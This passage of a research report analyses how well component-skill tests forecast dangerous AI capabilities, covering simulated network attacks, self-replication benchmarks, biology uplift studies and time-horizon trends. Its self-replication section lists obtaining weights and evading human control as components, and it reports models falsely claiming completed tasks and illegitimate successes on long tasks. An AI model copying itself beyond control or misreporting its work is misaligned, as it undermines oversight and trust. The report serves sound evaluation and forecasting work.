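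Error recovery was also hard to represent. Only two of the 19 source tests and three of the 100 questions chosen for GAIA covered it, although it may have been the most important ability that early agents lacked. PACE could still predict GAIA scores among recent models, perhaps because models with better general skills also recover better. That relationship might not hold for a model trained specifically to recover from errors.

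### When component scores are useful

Multiplying component scores works best when a task has only one practical route. Højmark and colleagues give the example of setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where an agent has to download the software, then create the wallet, then generate an address. Even for such a task, evaluators should start each step from the agent's own earlier work and find out what happens after a failure. Tasks such as building a website or finding a bug in a large program allow too many routes for a fixed list of steps to cover.

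Evaluators can test whether a chain calculation is reasonable by measuring neighbouring steps together. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of ten steps 90 percent of the time. Two neighbouring steps should then succeed together 81 percent of the time. If they succeed together only 60 percent of the time, their joint success rate is about 0.74 times the expected rate. If all nine connections have the same effect, the agent would complete the whole task about 2 percent of the time, instead of the 35 percent calculated from its separate scores. Testing pairs can still miss problems that appear only in longer chains, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro's four-step questions.

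For an ability that no system has yet shown, component scores are more useful for identifying what is missing than for predicting a success rate. If an agent always fails a step, from every starting point, and can't work around it, evaluators have good reason to think it will fail the whole task. Once it can do every step at least occasionally, its success rate on the whole task could be almost anything, so evaluators need to run the complete task.

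## Hacking, self-replication and biology: what component tests showed in advance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities since November 2023. It tests many skills separately and some complete tasks, so its results help show how much warning the separate scores gave of success on complete tasks. The clearest record is for hacking, because evaluators can let a system attack a simulated network without harming anyone.

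### From separate hacking skills to complete attacks

AISI tests individual skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". It grades the challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

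A real attack requires many such skills in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps as grouped into nine milestones. The original tests used a standard ReAct agent.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 completed steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

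The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI directed Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders or common security tools, and there was no penalty for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

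A newer version of the same model did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes systems for controlling physical equipment, in 3 of 10. If reliable integration means succeeding in at least half of attempts, it came about a month after the first complete attack on The Last Ones. The same interval averaged about 2.4 years in the five AI combinations with dates for both stages. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because earlier models had probably combined hacking skills in simpler attacks.

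AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted weak route like those in the earlier networks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The head of AISI said he had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

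| Simulated network | First reported success | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | April 2026 | Mythos 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: includes control of physical equipment, undefended | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened, no planted route | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 finished runs; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

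GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful attack on Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both worked without human help. AISI cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what ordinary users can do. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results are strong evidence that the models can get through a hardened network on their own, but weaker evidence that they could get through an actively defended one.

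### How early the hacking scores gave a warning

How much warning a forecaster had would have depended on which component result they treated as the alarm. Models first solved expert-level challenges in April 2025 at the earliest, up to a year before a model completed The Last Ones. A forecaster who waited for models to solve half of these challenges would have had much less time. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, published by gentic news, lists GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, at 52.4 percent. Unless an earlier model had already passed half, the forecaster would have had about a month's warning before Mythos.

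The table shows the approximate wait from each possible alarm. For Zero Energy, the wait starts with AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, although GPT-6 Astra may have solved it sooner.

| Alarm | Wait until The Last Ones | Wait until Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| First expert-level successes, April 2025 | 12 months | 19 months |
| Half of expert-level challenges, March 2026 | 1 month | 8 months |
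| Mythos's jump in exploiting flaws, April 2026 | None | 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending the trend would have predicted a model this capable around November 2026. That seven-month error is more than half the longest estimated warning time before The Last Ones.

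The index mostly measures how well a model exploits a known flaw. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much of an improvement at this. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so extra spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used, heavily audited data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

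Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. If so, exploitation was the limiting component, and it improved sharply in the same model that first completed The Last Ones. A forecaster waiting for exploitation to improve would have had no warning. However, The Last Ones contained a planted weakness, so it may not have required exceptional skill at exploitation, and Mythos's ability to sustain a long attack may have mattered more. The index also includes scores on The Last Ones and other complete attacks, so a forecaster could not use it as an independent predictor of them.

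IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to less precise signs too, including sophisticated hacking abilities in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The separate scores gave good reason to expect complete attacks eventually, but they were much less useful for predicting when.

### Similar skills, very different attacks

Component tests also poorly distinguished models that could complete an attack from those that couldn't. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos solved more than 85 percent of apprentice-level challenges, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Mythos stood out on the long attack. Harder component tests were more informative: on expert-level challenges, Mythos scored 68.6 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 percent, according to gentic news.

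By the time of Zero Energy, many of the separate tests had become too easy. Mythos had already solved AISI's six longest tasks in its narrow suite, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives separate scores for GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Setting these beside AISI's results shows how little the scores differed in comparison with the complete attacks:

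| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| AISI: Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 finished runs |

This does not refute the simple chain calculation. If an attack needs 30 independent steps, an agent with an 85 percent chance of success at each step completes it less than 1 percent of the time, and an agent with a 99.9 percent chance completes it 97 percent of the time. But nobody knew how many steps Zero Energy required, since it had no planned route. A perfect score on a limited set of challenges is also consistent with a success rate of either 99.9 or 97 percent, and at 97 percent the agent would complete the same attack only 40 percent of the time.

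The steps in The Last Ones give a rough check on the calculation. If every step were equally difficult and the first failure ended the attempt, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would correspond to a success rate of about 95 percent per step, and it should have completed the attack about 22 percent of the time. It failed in all ten attempts, which would happen about 9 percent of the time under these assumptions. Ten attempts are too few to rule them out, but the result also fits an attack in which the agent gets stuck on a few especially difficult steps.

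The component lists may also have been incomplete. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. A capture-the-flag challenge may require little of this if the necessary tools already exist. If original research was the ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked, a forecaster who tracked only familiar hacking skills would have missed the limiting component. AISI's comparison doesn't show whether this was the case, because GPT-6 Astra may have been better at everything.

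The separate scores still help identify what to test next. Both of Irregular's evasion scores are close to 50 percent, and Zero Energy required little evasion because nobody was defending the network. Evasion may therefore be the component that limits attacks on defended networks. In addition, GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack Irregular's fully hardened targets. AISI used different targets, so the two results do not contradict each other, but Irregular's makes it harder to generalise from Zero Energy to every hardened system.

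OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the next level, "Critical". AISI considers its own results consistent with a Critical rating for both newer models. OpenAI based its statement on preliminary tests of Astra, so the warning was not a forecast from an older model's components.

### Self-replication

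A self-replicating AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early attempt to measure this ability, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues grouped together acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to unfamiliar problems.

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, used a more detailed list. AISI started from the final outcome and worked backwards to what an AI system would need, which gave four components:

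- obtaining the model's weights, the learned numbers that the system needs in order to run
- installing a working copy on another computer
- acquiring money or computing power
- keeping access to the new computers and avoiding human control.

AISI divided these components into 20 families of tasks and tested seven models. The best model passed 15 families, but only 9 on the hardest version of each. To pass, it needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7 percent per attempt is enough. At that rate, an agent that had one attempt at each of four tasks in a row would complete all four about twice in 100,000 tries.

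AISI concluded that a model probably could not replicate by itself unless it could do all the tasks, and that even then it might fail to combine them. The main obstacles were passing identity checks, setting up copies that would keep running, and obtaining weights from well-protected systems. AISI expected better image generators to help models pass the identity checks.

The scores may also have understated what the models could do. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing a task without having done anything. A forecaster who counted these failures as a lack of ability could have overestimated how long dangerous capabilities would take to arrive.

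Models' success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. However, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI judged models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The models still had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a test much closer to the whole task. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, after a single prompt, spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy took over the next computer and started another copy there. The last one was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy in 33 percent of attempts, and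 the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 19 percent.

Palisade's experiment tested a different way for an AI system to replicate from the one RepliBench describes, and it avoided two of the obstacles on RepliBench's list. Alibaba publishes the weights of these models, so the agent did not have to extract them from a secure company system. The agent also took computing power from the machines it entered, so it did not need to earn money or pass an identity check to rent any.

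Whether the experiment counts as full self-replication depends on the last component, a copy's ability to survive while people try to remove it. Running for a few hours in a controlled test does not demonstrate that ability. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the system "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer, and people have dealt with worms for decades. The comparison is fair, but a worm that can find a different flaw on each computer may be harder to stop than one that always uses the same flaw.

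Whole-task tests have therefore shown models copying themselves across several machines, but not surviving in the wild. If the capability means only copying, it appeared before any published result showed a model passing every component on RepliBench's list, so the integration lag would be negative and the list would be wrong. If the capability includes long-term survival, it has not yet been demonstrated. Someone using RepliBench to decide when to prepare would first need to choose between these definitions, because a system that spreads widely for a day could do serious harm without surviving for a month.

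### Biology

The concern in biology is that an AI system could help people without specialist training to cause serious harm. Evaluators cannot safely test this complete task, so they test knowledge and planning separately or study permitted laboratory work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for several components:

| Component | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Models beat biology PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions | Early 2024 |
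| Written laboratory instructions | Models first produced feasible instructions, and laboratory work later confirmed some of them | Late 2024 |
| Advice when an experiment goes wrong | Models were up to 90 percent better than human experts | By late 2025 |
| Digital design of genetic material | Models could find the necessary information but struggled to finish a design | By late 2025 |

The design result is another case of models having the parts without being able to combine them. With search and other tools, models found the right entries in online databases but made errors when assembling a complete design. AISI did not report whether or when the models overcame these errors.

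AISI also measured uplift, the difference that access to AI makes to what people can do. Non-experts with an AI system had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a virology procedure (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the effect on the success rate depends on the internet-only group's rate. For example, odds 4.7 times as high would raise a success rate of 20 percent to about 54 percent, and a rate of 5 percent to about 20 percent.

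This is a large effect on writing, but someone still has to do the laboratory work. That requires materials, equipment and the skill to notice and correct mistakes that written instructions may not mention. A novice with excellent instructions can still contaminate a sample or misjudge a result. Robots do not yet remove this obstacle, since even GPT-6.2 Astra failed more often than it succeeded with a real robot.

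Materials and hands-on skill may therefore be the limiting components. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the share of novices with a feasible plan from 20 to 54 percent, but only 5 percent of those with a plan can carry it out. The share of novices who succeed rises from 1 to 2.7 percent. Most would still fail because AI has not improved their ability to carry out the plan, which is the hardest part.

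The opposing view is that AI can also improve the hardest part. A novice can describe a failed experiment and get advice that previously required an expert to be present. If such advice raised the success rate for carrying out a plan from 5 to 15 percent, overall success in the same example would reach 8.1 percent. AISI thinks that some of the barriers that limited risky research to trained specialists are eroding. Even the smaller increase could matter if many people tried, because the expected number of successes would still be 2.7 times as high.

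AISI's uplift result cannot settle the disagreement because it is based on feasible instructions, not finished experiments. Its troubleshooting tests come closer, but a novice may be unable to follow a model's advice even when it is better than an expert's. A laboratory trial comparing novices with and without AI would directly measure whether AI helps them complete experiments. It would still not cover access to restricted materials, which depends more on suppliers and laws than on the AI system.

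### Where the method worked

Hacking gives the component method its best support. Scores on tests of the relevant skills rose first, and complete attacks followed within about a year of the first expert-level successes. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had nearly equal scores, which counts against using the method to predict which model will succeed. The self-replication results are evidence against relying on a single list of components. The evidence from biology is inconclusive because there is no complete result to compare with the component results.

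| | Hacking | Self-replication | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did component scores rise first? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for knowledge and planning |
| Has a system completed the whole task? | Yes, on simulated networks without active defenders | Copying yes, long-term survival not shown | No public whole-task result |
| Wait after the components | 0 to 12 months before the first network, depending on the alarm | Negative for copying, if judged by RepliBench's full list | Unknown |
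| Bearing on the method | Supports a general alarm but not a precise date | Counts against a single fixed list | Undecided |

The self-replication list could be improved by treating each route separately. An agent that rents computers needs money and may need to pass an identity check, while an agent that breaks into computers needs hacking skills instead. If *t* is the date when a component on a route becomes available, the first date on which any route has all its components is

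*T* = min over routes (max over components *t*)

A forecaster finds the date when the last component of each route arrives, then takes the earliest of those dates. For example, if breaking into computers becomes possible in 2026 and renting them in 2028, the warning should come in 2026, even though the identity check is still an obstacle to renting.

The same correction would make the biological forecast depend less on progress in robotics. One route might require an AI system to control laboratory equipment, but another requires only a skilled person and an AI system that supplies the knowledge they lack. The AI components for the second route may already be available. Its timing would then depend on whether such a person exists and can get the materials, and a forecaster would learn little about either by testing newer models.

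## Extrapolating whole-task scores instead of tracking components

Many forecasters test AI systems on complete tasks, plot the scores against time and extend the line, without tracking components. Their main argument is that abilities tend to improve together. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that one number per model explains about 80 percent of the variation in scores across tests, so tracking components separately would add little information. A score on a complete task also reflects abilities that a list of components might omit, such as error recovery. If these forecasters are right, premise five hardly matters, because they don't need to infer performance on the whole task from its components.

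### From release date to test score

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast in February 2025, in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one:

*z* = *at* + *b*

Here *t* is the release date and *z* is the rating. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a score *y* on a particular test:

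*y* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*kz* + *m*)))

The data determine *a*, *b*, *k* and *m*. To forecast a score, one puts a future date into the first formula and the resulting rating into the second. The rating is useful because almost every leading model has one, while for any given agent test, many models have no score.

To check the method, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted the formulas to the first group and predicted the best scores in the second, then fitted them to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. Some of the periods they predicted lasted only two months, so the check is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

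They then forecast three agent tests. Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench of machine learning research tasks on which a human expert scores 1. The "simple scaffold" column assumes little effort to get the best performance from a model.

| Test | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffold | High mark, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
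| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

Five months before the January date, the best agents were close to the forecast's path. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, put the top score on SWE-bench Verified at about 75 percent in August 2025. A curve that passes 87 percent at the start of January and 90 percent in March would have been at about 76 to 80 percent in early August, one to five points too high. That error is smaller than the typical one in the back-test. However, this comparison checks the forecast's path rather than the January figure itself, and a forum comment is a weak source. According to the same commenter, the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted 85 percent by the end of that August, about ten points too high.

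Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. Ten more rating points could be a large improvement at one level and a small one at another. This is a serious problem for claims that AI is improving exponentially, but a smaller one for the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, which only requires that ratings keep rising at the same rate and that a given rating keeps corresponding to the same score.

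### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals complete tasks in software, machine learning and security while METR times them. Where there is no reliable time, METR mostly relies on experts' estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
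3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

A horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent works for two hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would.

The curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling choices, can be written as

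*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and 1.5 hours for 80 percent. Those two figures give a *β* of 2/3. On a 40-hour task, such a model would succeed 31 percent of the time.

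The same curve gives a 10 percent chance of success on a task of 324 hours. An attacker who can try many times might care more about this 10 percent horizon than about the 50 percent horizon. But METR's suite at the time had no task longer than 30 hours, so no data supports the curve at that length.

#### How fast the horizon grows

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released since 2019 better than a straight line, so it reports growth as a doubling time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196.5 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165.3 to 130.8 days.

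Using the recent trend instead of the long-run one roughly doubles the forecast for the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. From there, the best models would have reached about 21 hours by the end of 2026 at the long-run growth rate, or about 42 hours at the recent rate.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes facing this choice in January 2026. Her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. In early March, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours. By then Cotra considered her forecast far too low and guessed that the year-end horizon would be more than 100 hours.

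*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models had reached a time horizon of about a work week by November, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, her January median was too low by more than a third, and the result was at the edge of her range. Her March guess looks too high so far. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks again in the meantime.

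#### What the measurement can support

The growth rate of METR's time horizon estimates is more dependable than the estimates themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large moves a forecast date by about four months.

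The same proportional increase in human task time also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can hide periods when progress was easier or harder.

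Uncertainty is largest at the top of the scale, where forecasters of dangerous capabilities most need precision. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and many of those estimates were guesses. According to Metavert, METR also found that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

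### One hacking forecast, made from the trend

The Last Ones, the UK government's simulated attack on a small company network, takes a human expert about 20 hours. This makes it possible to see what METR's trend would have predicted. If the horizon is *h* hours and doubles every *d* days, it reaches 20 hours after

*d* × log₂(20/*h*) days

| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 20 hours |
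|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5: 5 hours, November 2025 | 196.5 days | December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: 5 hours, November 2025 | 130.8 days | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours, February 2026 | 130.8 days | May 2026 |

In tests reported in May 2026, a model completed the attack in more than half of its attempts for the first time. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 would have given a date about three or seven months too late. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 would have given the right month, with about two months' notice once METR had corrected its estimate. However, the interval for that model's horizon was wide enough to allow any date up to October, including one already past.

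This improves on the component scores, which gave either a year's warning without a date or only about a month's warning. But it is one case, calculated after the outcome. METR's tasks also cover more than hacking, and its horizons vary widely between fields. The late forecasts from Opus 4.5 are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend in hacking.

### What each method can miss

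Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero. Before GPT-6 Astra, every score for complete attacks on Zero Energy, the hardened network, was zero, so a forecaster looking only at those scores couldn't have told whether the first success was a month or ten years away.

The time horizon partly avoids this problem, because a forecaster can estimate how long a person would need for a task that no AI system has done. But some abilities don't seem to depend much on task length. METR published updated results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. These models could finish a week of programming,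 so their programming horizon was a poor guide to how well they could design evaluations.

General ratings also hide differences between abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A forecaster who used the general index to predict which model was better at software engineering would have picked the wrong one.

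Scores on tidy tasks can also exaggerate what a system does in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from a general index with figures from work inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real work improves as fast as test scores, a factor of 33 is a lag of about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam argues that real work improves much more slowly, so the lag would keep growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it sets for employees.

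It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to dangerous capabilities. A company needs an agent that works most of the time, but a criminal may need only one success in many attempts. On the other hand, attacking a defended network is probably more like messy real work than a tidy test.

A component list is more useful than a trend in whole-task scores when no model has completed the task, because there are no successes to extrapolate from. For example, no model has yet survived in the wild, but if evaluators know that a model cannot keep access to a computer after entering it, they know what to test in the next model. The list fails if it omits a component that matters, as "tool use plus planning" omitted error recovery. Whole-task scores would have reflected error recovery automatically, but evaluators could not have learned from the trend that this was the ability to watch.

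### Whether integration breaks the trend

If developers combine components at a fairly steady rate, the trend in whole-task scores already includes the effects, and tracking components separately adds little. But extrapolating the trend will miss a sudden jump caused by a new combination. The evidence on whether progress is steady or sudden is mixed, and the answer depends partly on how broad the test is.

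#### Tools and scaffolds added after training

Scaffolds can quickly improve a model that has already been trained, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on SWE-bench Verified showed. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would reach 90 percent on this test in March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with the simple scaffold, so better scaffolding was equivalent to about 22 months of progress in models. On Cybench the difference was only six months, probably because people had put less effort into scaffolds for it.

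These differences show that the trend depends on which scores go into it, though integration is not their only cause. A line through the best public results includes the gains from past scaffolds, and will include future gains if scaffolds keep improving at the same rate. A line through simple-scaffold results leaves out most of the gains from scaffolds.

Cybench may be the more worrying case. If its small difference reflects a lack of effort, someone who built a much better hacking scaffold could move well ahead of the trend without training a new model.

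METR's horizon already includes some of these gains, because METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model and adjusts it on a separate set of tasks before the main test. Up to early 2025, much of the horizon's growth seems to have come from agents becoming more reliable, adapting better to mistakes, and improving at reasoning and tool use. To that extent, the steady trend partly reflected the combination of components.

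#### Reasoning models and a change of slope

Written reasoning combined with reinforcement learning first reached the public in OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The change was large enough to test whether combining components breaks the trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the time horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, and he saw no very large jumps.

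The new combination therefore appears to have steepened the trend without breaking it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, suggests that no slowdown had come by November 2026.

A change of slope is hard to notice early. Suppose the doubling time falls from 210 to 135 days. After six months the horizon is only 1.4 times as long as the old trend predicts, and after a year it is almost twice as long. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a forecaster might need a year or more to be sure of the change from any one model's horizon. Someone tracking components could have seen in March 2022 that researchers had combined written reasoning with a simple form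 of reinforcement learning. That would have been a reason to expect faster progress, but not enough to calculate how much faster.

The trend can also speed up for reasons unrelated to a new combination. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate well. If the estimate is right, both methods will give dates that are too late, because they rely on data from a slower period.

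#### Jumps on narrow tests

Larger jumps appear on individual tasks. METR's suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, which METR scores as pass or fail. Opus 4.5 passed four of them in 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of its attempts. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed the same four in 100, 100, 86 and 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the suite's public tasks.

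An average over many tasks smooths out jumps like these, since they rarely all happen at once. Pimpale and colleagues mention earlier research that could predict language models' combined performance on a large collection of tasks, but not their performance on individual tasks. A dangerous capability is usually more like an individual task than a large collection of them. A forecaster can therefore be right about the general trend and still be surprised by a model that suddenly learns to exploit software flaws.

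### An experiment to compare the methods

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that few forecasts in the field have known outcomes, which makes it hard to judge any method. They also call for monitoring that can detect sudden changes instead of only extending trends. Directly comparing whole-task extrapolation with component tracking would help with both problems.

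Evaluators would choose a set of complete tasks, some that the best systems occasionally pass and some that no system has passed. They would fix the pass mark, tools, human help and computing budget for each. One team would then publish a list of each task's components and use past integration lags to forecast when a system will pass the task. Another team would forecast from ratings or time horizons without seeing the lists. Both teams would register their forecasts on the same day, giving the probability that a system will pass each task within 6, 12 and 24 months.

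The Brier score is a simple way to grade the forecasts. It is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if a system passed and 0 if not, so lower is better. If the component team gives a task a 20 percent chance and the trend team gives it 70 percent, success would add 0.64 to the first team's total and 0.09 to the second's. Failure would add 0.04 and 0.49, respectively. Tasks that no system passes still count, which avoids the bias from leaving out unfinished combinations.

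The most useful tasks would be those on which the methods disagree. If a task takes a person two hours but requires an ability all current models lack, the trend team should expect models to do it soon, while the component team should expect it to take much longer. If a task takes a person a month but needs only components that already work well, the component team should predict the earlier date. A third team could use both kinds of information to test whether component lists improve a trend forecast even if they do worse alone.

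The experiment would have to cover many model releases. If one new model passes 15 tasks in the same week, those results count as far fewer than 15 independent tests, because a single improvement may explain them all.

Evaluators could also use the experiment to measure how much integration contributes. They would keep older models and scaffolds, then test the old models in new scaffolds and the new models in old scaffolds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model in an old scaffold passes 10 percent of tasks. A new scaffold alone raises this to 20 percent, a new model alone raises it to 30 percent, and the two together raise it to 70 percent. Adding the two separate gains to the original 10 percent would give 40 percent, so the other 30 points come from the combination. The usual trend line would show a rise from 10 to 70 percent without separating these causes.

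## How much warning component tracking could give

Whether a forecast comes from components or from a trend, it helps only if people can finish preparing before the dangerous system arrives. The usable warning *W* is

*W* = *L* − (*N* + *S*)

Here *L* is the integration lag, *N* is the time people take to notice the limiting component, and *S* is the time they need to put safeguards in place. If *W* is negative, the safeguards come too late.

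### An invented example

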